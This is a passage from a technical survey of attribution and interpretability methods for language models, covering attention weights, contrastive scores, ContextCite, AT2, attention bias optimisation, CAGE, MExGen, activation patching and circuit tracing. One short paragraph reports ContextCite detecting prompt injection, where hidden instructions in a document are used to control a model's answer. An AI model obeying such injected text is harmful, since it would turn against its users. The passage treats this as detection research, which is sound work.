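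They also argued that different attention weights should lead to different predictions. When they shuffled the weights and kept the rest of the network fixed, the output often barely changed. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but the prediction was practically the same. The exception was texts that the network classified as describing diabetes. A few telling words probably decided those cases, and moving the weights away from them changed the prediction.

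Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the second argument. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them, and that an alternative explanation doesn't prove the original one false. They also ran four experiments.

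"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested networks with all attention weights forced to be equal. On two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so the networks hardly needed attention there, and changing the weights could not show whether attention works as an explanation. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper then compared eight networks trained from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies between training runs. The weights varied widely for texts about patients without diabetes, which made the alternative weights that "Attention is not Explanation" had found for those texts less surprising.

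In their third experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the trained attention weights to a simple network that looked at each word in isolation. In the fourth, they trained a second full network to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. They found such networks, but the attention weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found by searching separately for each text. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores with weights from each source.

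| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights were the most useful on three tasks and nearly tied for first on the fourth, so they clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show that the original network used those words in proportion to their weights, and the rival networks are evidence that similar predictions can come with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, so the two papers disagree less than their titles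 suggest.

A transformer has many attention heads in each layer, and each layer further mixes the information at each position. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether small generative models behave differently when they attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every head, before the softmax, which raised the attention on them by 16–24%. The change had no effect on prediction in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, seemed to harm a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and had mixed effects that roughly cancelled in a fourth model. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information stored at their positions, and that the amount of attention they receive matters less. However, they confirmed the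 increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens. Changing every head in the same way could also hide the effects of a few important heads.

### Why this token and not that one?

A language model chooses between tens of thousands of tokens, whereas a classifier might choose between two classes. Grammar, topic, tone and other considerations all narrow the choice at once, and an explanation of one token's score mixes them together. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Gradient times input gives the highest score to "from" because the next word has to be a verb ending in "-ing", but that doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying".

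Their solution is to explain the difference between the target token $y_t$ and an alternative $y_f$, called the foil. If $q$ is the model's output for a token, such as its logit, the gradient becomes

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big),$$

and either the norm or the dot product turns it into a word score. With the dot product, the contrastive score is simply the word's score for the target minus its score for the foil. If "from" scores 5 for both "barking" and "crying", it now scores zero. If "dog" scores 2 for "barking" and 0 for "crying", it keeps its 2. Norms cannot be subtracted in this way, so they require the gradient of the difference itself. In Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favours it over "walking".

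They tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" is the evidence for "themselves" rather than "herself". In GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked such evidence higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. The advantage of contrastive over ordinary scores tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. Like other plausibility tests, this one assumes that the model uses the evidence a grammarian would.

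Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The improvement from contrast was statistically significant but small. In the half of cases where the model preferred the wrong word, accuracy with contrastive scores was 52.3%, barely better than guessing.

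The method also needs a suitable foil, which may not exist. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for foils in failures of small Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. They located the first token at which an answer went wrong, then looked for a replacement that would put the model back on course. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1. They found suitable pairs for 41% of failures in mathematics, 21% in following instructions, 20% in coding and 17% in long tasks for AI agents. Looser criteria would admit more cases. Where they found a pair, the scores were informative about only some failures. Many errors in long answers may not result from a choice between two tokens.

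### The Attribution Contract

Even with a good foil, a contrastive score explains only one of the many predictions behind an answer. Each token the model generates also becomes an input to later predictions. Li and colleagues had already seen the effect of this in a network trained to repeat its input sentence. As the network generated more words, its predictions depended less on the input sentence and more on the words it had already generated. When it produced "boring", the gradients were larger for the generated words "plot" and "is" than for "boring" in the input.

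Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the researcher states what the scores explain. This statement, called the Attribution Contract, has five elements, abbreviated SCOPE: the model score, the conditioning (what is held fixed), the output, the generation process and the eligible inputs (those that can receive an attribution score).

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The table shows three contracts for explaining the result.

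| Element | Next token, explained by all earlier text | Next token, explained by the prompt | Whole answer, explained by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S**core | Log probability of "noir" | Log probability of "noir" | Sum of the log probabilities of all the answer's tokens |
| **C**onditioning | Nothing held fixed | "Le chien est" held fixed | Whole answer held fixed |
| **O**utput | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
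| **P**rocess | One token after another | One token after another | One token after another |
| **E**ligible inputs | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Prompt | Prompt |

Text that is held fixed stays in the model's input but cannot receive a score. In Integrated Gradients, its embeddings keep their real values along the whole path. If "Le chien est" can receive a score, it gets most of the attribution for "noir", because it helps predict what kind of word comes next. If it is held fixed, most of the attribution falls on "black". Both results are correct, but the second measures only the influence of the text that is not held fixed.

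Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading scores over all the earlier text as if they were scores over the source alone. Suppose someone finds an invented fact in a model's summary of a document, scores all the earlier text, and finds that most of the attribution falls on the summary's own previous words. They would be wrong to conclude from this that the document played no part in the error, because the scores show only which tokens helped predict the next one. To find out which part of the document contributed, they need to hold the summary so far fixed and score only the document. The distinction matters because the first result points to a problem in how the model continues its own text, and the second to a passage in the source.

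Holding the generated text fixed leaves out the prompt's indirect influence, which acts through earlier generated tokens. For example, the instruction to translate into French may score low for "noir" because "Le chien est" already makes it clear that the answer is in French. But the model wrote those earlier words in French because of the instruction. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents one of the methods designed to trace this influence through the generated tokens.

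### What changes when the contract changes

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, using 120 short factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. When all earlier text was eligible, the attribution, counted by absolute size, fell on the following parts:

| Part of the text | Share of the attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat formatting tokens | 36% |
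| The model's own generated tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (general instructions) | 10% |

Much of the formatting share went to the start-of-text token, which has no content of its own. Anyone who took these scores as an explanation in terms of the question would be wrong about most of the total. The exact shares would probably differ for long answers, which contain much more generated text.

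Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two sets of attribution scores was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens were the same. Changing the output being explained had a similar effect. The correlation was 0.57 between rankings for the logit and the log probability, and 0.47 between those for the log probability and the probability. At any single point, the gradients of the log probability and the probability rank the inputs identically, because the second gradient is the first multiplied by the probability $p$. But $p$ changes along the path of Integrated Gradients, so the two versions weight parts of the path differently.

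OLMoE also shows how completeness can fail. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each of its layers has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. As Integrated Gradients scales the embeddings from zero to their real values, the router may switch experts and make the output jump. Suppose the output stays at 0 until the switch and at 1 after it. The gradient is zero on both sides, so Integrated Gradients attributes none of the change to the inputs, even though the output rose by 1.

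To measure this, Nguyen compared the total attribution with the actual change in output on 60 of the questions. When the router chose experts afresh at each point on the path, the median gap was 56% of the actual change with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Adding points normally narrows the gap, but here the effect was erratic. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the gap fell steadily from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. Results were broadly similar for two other mixture-of-experts models. Switching between experts therefore explains much, but not all, of the failure. Freezing the router also means that the scores no longer include the prompt's influence on which experts the model uses.

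Nguyen also ran the method on Steerling-8B, which fills in masked words over several rounds and keeps the order of those choices fixed during attribution. The gap for its base version shrank from 97% with one point to 18% with 256 points. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with the frozen router.

The scores for OLMoE were useful despite the gap. Nguyen removed or restored tokens in order of their scores and compared the results with those from random orders. The score-based order did better for 91% of the predicted tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with performance on either test (−0.26 and −0.22). A large gap means the scores cannot be read as shares of the output, but their ranking may still identify the tokens that matter most.

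## Scoring prompt tokens in large language models

Nguyen's experiments used short questions and answers, but people now give language models whole articles or legal files and get back several paragraphs. The most useful explanation is then often the passage that led the model to write a particular statement. Finding that passage is called context attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes text that caused a statement, which the methods below are meant to identify, from text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, the misread sentence caused the false statement even though nothing in the source supports it.

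Researchers usually judge the scores by the top-$k$ drop, a form of comprehensiveness that measures how far the statement's log probability falls without the $k$ highest-scoring parts. A related measure is the correlation, across many random removals, between the total score of the remaining parts and the statement's probability. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still lists these two as the existing measures. Both treat the effect of removal as the truth, which is safer for whole sentences than for single words because an article usually still reads normally with a sentence missing.

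### Relevance rules for attention

Basic relevance propagation is roughly equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. It should keep total relevance the same at every layer, but two operations in transformers prevent this.

Gradient times input gives misleading totals for two operations in a transformer, multiplication and layer normalisation. An attention head multiplies an attention weight $a$ by a value $v$, both of which depend on the input. Gradient times input gives each a score of $av$, so the scores add up to twice the product. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so doubling the vector doesn't change the output. The scores for the vector's entries therefore always add up to zero, however much the output depends on them.

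Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give each operation its own rule. They split the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so if $a = 0.5$ and $v = 4$, each gets 1 instead of 2. They pass relevance straight through normalisation layers, which amounts to treating the divisor as a constant, and handle the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pass-through rule for the nonlinear functions in MLP layers, and notes that early versions for transformers did not redistribute relevance through these layers.

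The result is still close to the old gradient calculation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is a gradient computed with the altered rules. It therefore costs about as much as one backward pass, and the same pass also scores the activations inside the model. Achtibat et al. report more faithful scores than earlier methods gave on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

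The rules are design choices, and nothing in the model requires relevance to be split equally between an attention weight and a value. *Revisiting LRP* points out that the rules also ignore the positional encoding, which gives the model each token's position. Some relevance belongs to the positional encoding, so ignoring it means the total relevance is not conserved.

### Fitting a linear model to random removals

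ContextCite adapts LIME to long contexts. It splits the context into $d$ parts, usually sentences, and removes a random half of them on average. It then runs the model to find the probability $p$ of the original statement given the shortened context. The model does not write a new answer, so each trial takes one forward pass. After $n$ trials, ContextCite chooses the scores $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

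$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - b - w \cdot v_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|,$$

where $v_i$ has a 1 for every sentence kept in trial $i$ and a 0 for every sentence removed. The logarithm turns a probability, which cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, into a number that a linear model can fit. The last term pushes most scores to exactly zero.

That term reduces the number of trials the method needs. Fitting 98 scores would normally take at least 98 trials, but in one example ContextCite scored 98 sentences with 32 trials. This works only if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues tested this condition on news summaries and questions about long documents, and found that removing a sentence rarely changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

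The ContextCite paper tested its method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat gradient norms, averaged attention weights, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Averaged attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi.

Random removal has an advantage over single removal when a document repeats information. If two sentences both contain the answer, removing either one changes little, as with the saturating function at (1, 1). Some random trials remove both, so the fitted model can assign importance to both. The model still can't show that either sentence alone would have been enough.

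One practical test of ContextCite used prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to control the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A person would still have to read the flagged text, because a legitimate article can also rank first.

### Learning which attention heads to use

The uneven results for averaged attention suggest that some heads are informative and others are not. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$. Their method, AT2, scores a source $s$ as

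$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to the source while the model writes the statement. To learn the coefficients, they blocked attention to random sets of tokens and fitted the scores to the resulting changes in probability.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, from 2,000 examples with 32 trials each. Scoring a new statement then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. ContextCite uses 32 passes per statement, so AT2 starts to save computation after about 2,000 statements.

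AT2 did about as well as fitting a new linear model to many removals for each statement, even when its training examples came from a different task. The test included DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model that writes out its thoughts before answering, and AT2 also scored the sentences of those thoughts. In the old dispute over attention, this result shows that attention weights do carry information about influence, but that experiments are needed to find which heads to use.

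AT2 and ContextCite learn from the effects of removing parts of the prompt, which are also what the tests measure. The comparison with gradients is therefore somewhat unequal, as it was in Han and colleagues' experiment.

### A message hidden in irrelevant text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, used a test that does not define importance by removal. They hid a short message in a long passage about unrelated things, such as a weekend on an island off Maine. The message was "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", and the prompt ended by asking for the password. They first made sure that the model answered correctly. They then scored every token's importance to the answer "Yin" and measured the hit ratio:

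$$H = \frac{\text{score of the system prompt, the message and the question}}{\text{score of all tokens}}.$$

They varied the length of the passage and averaged over different positions of the message. Most of the work used Llama-2-7B. The seven methods were:

- gradient norm
- gradient times input
- attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers
- TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling
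- AtMan, which suppresses attention to a token and measures the effect
- TDD, which tracks how the model's leaning towards particular words shifts from token to token
- AT2

Even in the shortest prompts, over half of the total score fell on the irrelevant passage, and at 10,000 tokens over 90% did. The table gives hit ratios in per cent for the six methods with exact figures, for a baseline that scores every token equally, and for the researchers' own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO).

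| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 2,000 | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 | Mistral-7B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 16.7 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 31.7 | 18.8 | 15.4 |

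A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters gave similar figures, with 5.0% for AT2 and 15.4% for ABO at 10,000 tokens. In an AT2 heat map, much of the misplaced score fell on common function words and punctuation.

### How much of the collapse is dilution?

The hit ratio would fall in longer prompts even if a method worked equally well at every length. The equal-scores row shows that about 75 tokens counted as relevant in the Llama prompts. Suppose a method gives each relevant token $r$ times the score of an average irrelevant one. In a prompt of $L$ tokens, the hit ratio is then

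$$H = \frac{75r}{75r + (L - 75)}.$$

With $r = 10$, the relevant text receives 45% of the score at 1,000 tokens and 7% at 10,000. Keeping half of the score on the relevant text at 10,000 tokens would require an $r$ of about 132. Non-negative scores can avoid dilution only if they are almost exactly zero for nearly every irrelevant token.

Solving for $r$ gives about 3.3 for AT2 on Llama at 1,000 tokens, 5.7 at 2,000 and 3.7 at 4,000. On Mistral, AT2's $r$ rose from 3.3 at 1,000 tokens to about 8 at 10,000, while its hit ratio fell from 20% to 6%. So AT2 separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better in the longer prompt, and dilution accounts for the whole fall in the hit ratio. Dilution does not explain the gradient methods' poor results. For gradient times input on Llama, $r$ was about 0.9 at 4,000 tokens, so relevant tokens scored slightly less than irrelevant ones.

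The hit ratio also depends on how unequal the scores are, a problem Huang and Chan found in soft deletion tests. If $r$ is 10, squaring every score raises $r$ to 100. At 10,000 tokens, this increases the hit ratio from 7% to 43% without changing any token's rank.

Zhang and colleagues ran a pruning test that depends only on how the tokens are ranked. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about what was left. With half of the tokens removed, accuracy was 79.6% with gradient norms and 81.2% with AT2, compared with 45.5% for the equal-scores baseline. With 90% removed, accuracy was 41.0% with gradient norms, 56.0% with AT2, 65.1% with ABO and 3.6% for the baseline. A method can therefore assign most of its total score to the wrong tokens and still be useful for choosing which tokens to keep.

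### Do the distractors really have no influence?

The test assumes that the irrelevant passage has no influence on the answer. Zhang and colleagues made this plausible by using a made-up place name and a question that needs no reasoning, but they did not measure the passage's influence. They could have deleted parts of the passage and recorded the probability of "Yin".

The assumption may not hold. Attention weights sum to one, so every added token can take some attention away from the message. In other tasks, irrelevant text clearly affects answers. Researchers improved a model's answers to questions about several documents by using scores from either ContextCite or AT2 to keep only the most important parts of the context. If a distractor lowers the probability of the right answer, a faithful signed score for it is negative, and a method that reports only the size of an effect correctly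 gives it a positive score.

These effects are probably too small to account for the gradient methods' poor results, since it is hard to see how a typical word about Maine could matter more than a typical word of the message or question. But they do make a hit ratio of 100% an unreliable target, because a perfectly faithful method might score 80% if thousands of distractors each had a tiny effect.

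### Attention Bias Optimization

ABO grew out of an experiment with three contradictory messages, which gave the password as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". At first the model answered "Yin". Zhang and colleagues then added increasingly large constants to the second message's attention scores before the softmax. The probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed.

ABO gives every token $i$ its own constant $\alpha_i$, shared by all heads and layers, and searches for the values that minimise

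$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

where $y$ is the output token to explain and $\sigma$ squeezes each constant into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards attention to tokens that make $y$ more likely. The second makes attention to any token costly, so the constants should stay high only where the model needs them. Their final sizes are the scores. The search takes 50 to 200 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs.

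ABO's reported accuracy gain of 10–30% is in percentage points of the hit ratio. At 10,000 tokens, ABO roughly triples the best earlier result but still leaves about 85% of the score on irrelevant text. The penalty also favours concentrated scores, which helps on a test where a few tokens hold the whole answer. The better pruning results are stronger evidence for ABO, because concentration alone does not help with pruning.

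ABO measures what extra attention would do, which can differ from what the model did. When used to explain "Vin", it should score the second message highly, even though the model answered "Yin". Zhang and colleagues used this property to correct mistakes. They took 50 school mathematics problems that a model had got wrong by misreading a word such as "remaining", and raised the attention on that word. The model then solved 45 of them. They chose the words by hand, so the result shows that attention can steer the model but does not test ABO's scores.

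### Passing credit through generated text

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents CAGE, a method Chase Walker and Rickard Ewetz designed to trace the prompt's indirect influence through earlier sentences of the answer. The methods described so far don't trace this influence.

CAGE first applies any ordinary method to every generated sentence, scoring the prompt and all earlier generated sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to one for each generated sentence. If $A$ is the resulting table, with one row for each sentence receiving influence, the total influence along all routes is

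$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The power $A^2$ covers routes through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ covers routes through two, and so on. The sum always has finitely many terms because a sentence can influence only later ones.

In the French translation from the previous section, suppose "noir" gets 0.1 of its score from the instruction to translate, 0.5 from "The dog is black" and 0.4 from "Le chien est", which in turn gets 0.5 from the instruction and 0.5 from the English sentence. The instruction's total is then $0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and the English sentence's is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. All the credit given to the generated words has been reassigned to the prompt, which also avoids the self-attribution fallacy.

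Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They combined it with five scoring methods and compared each combination with the method's usual version, which adds up only the direct scores. On mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, they measured coverage, the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by at most 134%, from 0.196 to 0.458. Even in that case, more than half of the relevant sentences fell outside the range. Coverage fell from 0.160 to 0.151 with Integrated Gradients on the larger Llama model.

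The deletion tests gave smaller but more consistent gains. CAGE won all 40 comparisons on the mathematics problems, by 16% on average, and all 40 on the two other tasks, by 11% on average. These results are better evidence of faithfulness than the 40% coverage gain in the paper's abstract, because coverage assumes a model should rely about equally on every relevant sentence. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with ContextCite, AT2 or MExGen, a method for models that return only text.

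Because the scaling step makes the influence of earlier text on each generated sentence add up to one, CAGE cannot show that a sentence came mainly from what the model learned in training. ContextCite can show this by giving every source a score near zero. Walker and Ewetz also say that the graph is an abstraction and not a direct account of the model's computation, and that multiplying influences along a route is a linear simplification.

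### Models that return only text

When a commercial model returns only text, a researcher can still change the prompt and read the new answer. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen for this situation.

MExGen replaces the missing probability with a measure of how similar the new answer is to the original. In one example, a model answers a question about Beyoncé's birthplace with "She was born and raised in Houston". Removing "and raised" from the source text changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4 for similarity. Removing the whole sentence about Houston changes it to "Not in the context", which scores 0.01.

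To limit the number of calls, MExGen scores sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again. Its version of LIME, C-LIME, needs roughly five to ten calls per unit. For a document of 40 sentences with 25 words each, scoring every word at five calls per unit would take 5,000 calls. Scoring the sentences takes 200, and splitting the top two into words leaves 88 units, which take another 440. This works only if the first round finds the right sentences. C-LIME also removes only a few units at a time, so it can miss a fact that the document repeats many times.

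Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-scoring text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, an existing version of SHAP for text, in seven of eight combinations of model and data. On questions for Llama-3-8B, the area was 56.4 for C-LIME and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, to rank the parts of its own input by importance. C-LIME beat these rankings on two sets of summaries, by 12.7 to 10.5 and by 14.1 to 13.5.

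Text similarity only partly substitutes for probability. In one test, scores from the two had rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.58. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought scores from a text-only measure explained the model better, and 35% chose scores from probabilities. These preferences are evidence about plausibility, since the participants could not see what the model had computed.

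| Method | Access needed | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Weights and activations | About one forward and one backward pass |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given answer | 32 to 256 forward passes |
| AT2 | Attention weights or hidden states | Under half a forward pass, after about 64,000 for training |
| ABO | Gradients and control of attention | 50 to 200 forward and backward passes per output token |
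| CAGE | Same as the scoring method it uses | That method's cost for every generated sentence |
| MExGen | Text only | For C-LIME, about 5 to 10 generated answers per unit |

Some researchers reduce the computation by scoring with a smaller model instead of the target model. *AttriBoT* (2024) does this to approximate the effect of removing one source at a time, and found that the smaller the model, the less its scores matched the target model's. Shilpika and colleagues have tested their replacement-based scores, which require the model's full next-token probabilities, on eight models but only seven prompts.

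Changing the prompt is the only one of these approaches that tests a closed model directly, but it is also possible to get scores indirectly. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) collect prompts and answers from a model and train a separate network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a given part of the answer. This second network needs no further calls to the model. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, because a sentence can match an answer well without having caused it.

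Reasoning models can also name their sources themselves. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) asks a model to end its answer with a list of the outside information it relied on, then compares the list with a separate test of what influenced the answer. It counts two kinds of error: omissions, where the list leaves out an influential source, and false attributions, where it includes a source that had no influence. The overall score is one minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that never credits a source gets 0.5, no matter how rarely sources influence its answers.

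## Intervention: replacing activations, and estimating the effect with gradients

To test whether the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step between the Dallas prompt and "Austin", researchers can change an activation and measure how the output changes. They usually use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. The clean prompt could be "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The changed prompt could have "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which makes "Sacramento" the right answer. The procedure has four steps:

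1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the output to be explained, such as the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento".
2. Run the model on the changed prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Subtract the output in step 1 from the new output.

If $a$ is the clean activation, $a'$ is the saved one and $M$ is the output as a function of that activation, the effect of the patch is

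$$M(a') - M(a).$$

Suppose the logit difference is 5 on the clean prompt and drops to 1 when a researcher patches one attention head at the word "is". The effect is −4, so the head probably carries information that distinguishes the two cities or their states. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every component and position gives a kind of saliency map of the model's internal components.

Patching can also go in the opposite direction, copying clean activations into the run on the changed prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calls this denoising and the original direction noising. Noising tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the answer, and denoising tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. The results can disagree. Suppose the output is $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now internal activations that are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the changed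 run. Noising either one has no effect, but denoising either one raises the output from 0 to 1. If the output is instead the product $x_1 x_2$, noising either one lowers it from 1 to 0, and denoising either one has no effect.

### Causal tracing of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used denoising to look for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", instead of writing a second prompt. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They called this causal tracing.

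Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single residual stream vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring vectors near the end of the model at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

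Meng and colleagues tested the role of the MLP layers by holding them at their noisy values while restoring a vector earlier in the model. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then had no effect, but it still had one when they held attention at its noisy values instead. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt.

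They also tested this idea by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer to insert a new fact. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this success is weak evidence that the original fact was stored in the edited layer. Changing a layer might change the answer even if that layer normally plays little part in producing it.

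### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a whole behaviour through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". The logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

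Their changed prompts replaced the original two names with three unrelated ones. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that alters what a head sends to chosen later components but leaves its other connections alone. This let them work backwards from the output, starting with "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. Other heads steer the name movers away from "John" and depend in turn on heads that detect that "John" has appeared twice. Overall, the model finds the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the other.

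The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages over the changed prompts, and 87% of the original logit difference remained. They left the MLP layers intact, so the circuit explains only the heads' part in the task.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model rules out names that appear twice, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

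Other results showed that the circuit was incomplete. Disabling all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. Even with these "backup name movers" added to the circuit, a systematic search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 logits. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model's logit difference than the 26-head circuit did. Reproducing a model's output therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes everything that matters.

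### Attribution patching

Exact patching requires one forward pass for each component at each position. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for the individual neurons of a large model. Kramár and colleagues calculate that DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed estimating all the effects at once with a method called attribution patching. It approximates the output near the clean activation with a first-order Taylor expansion:

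$$M(a') \approx M(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

Moving $M(a)$ to the left gives the estimated effect of the patch:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

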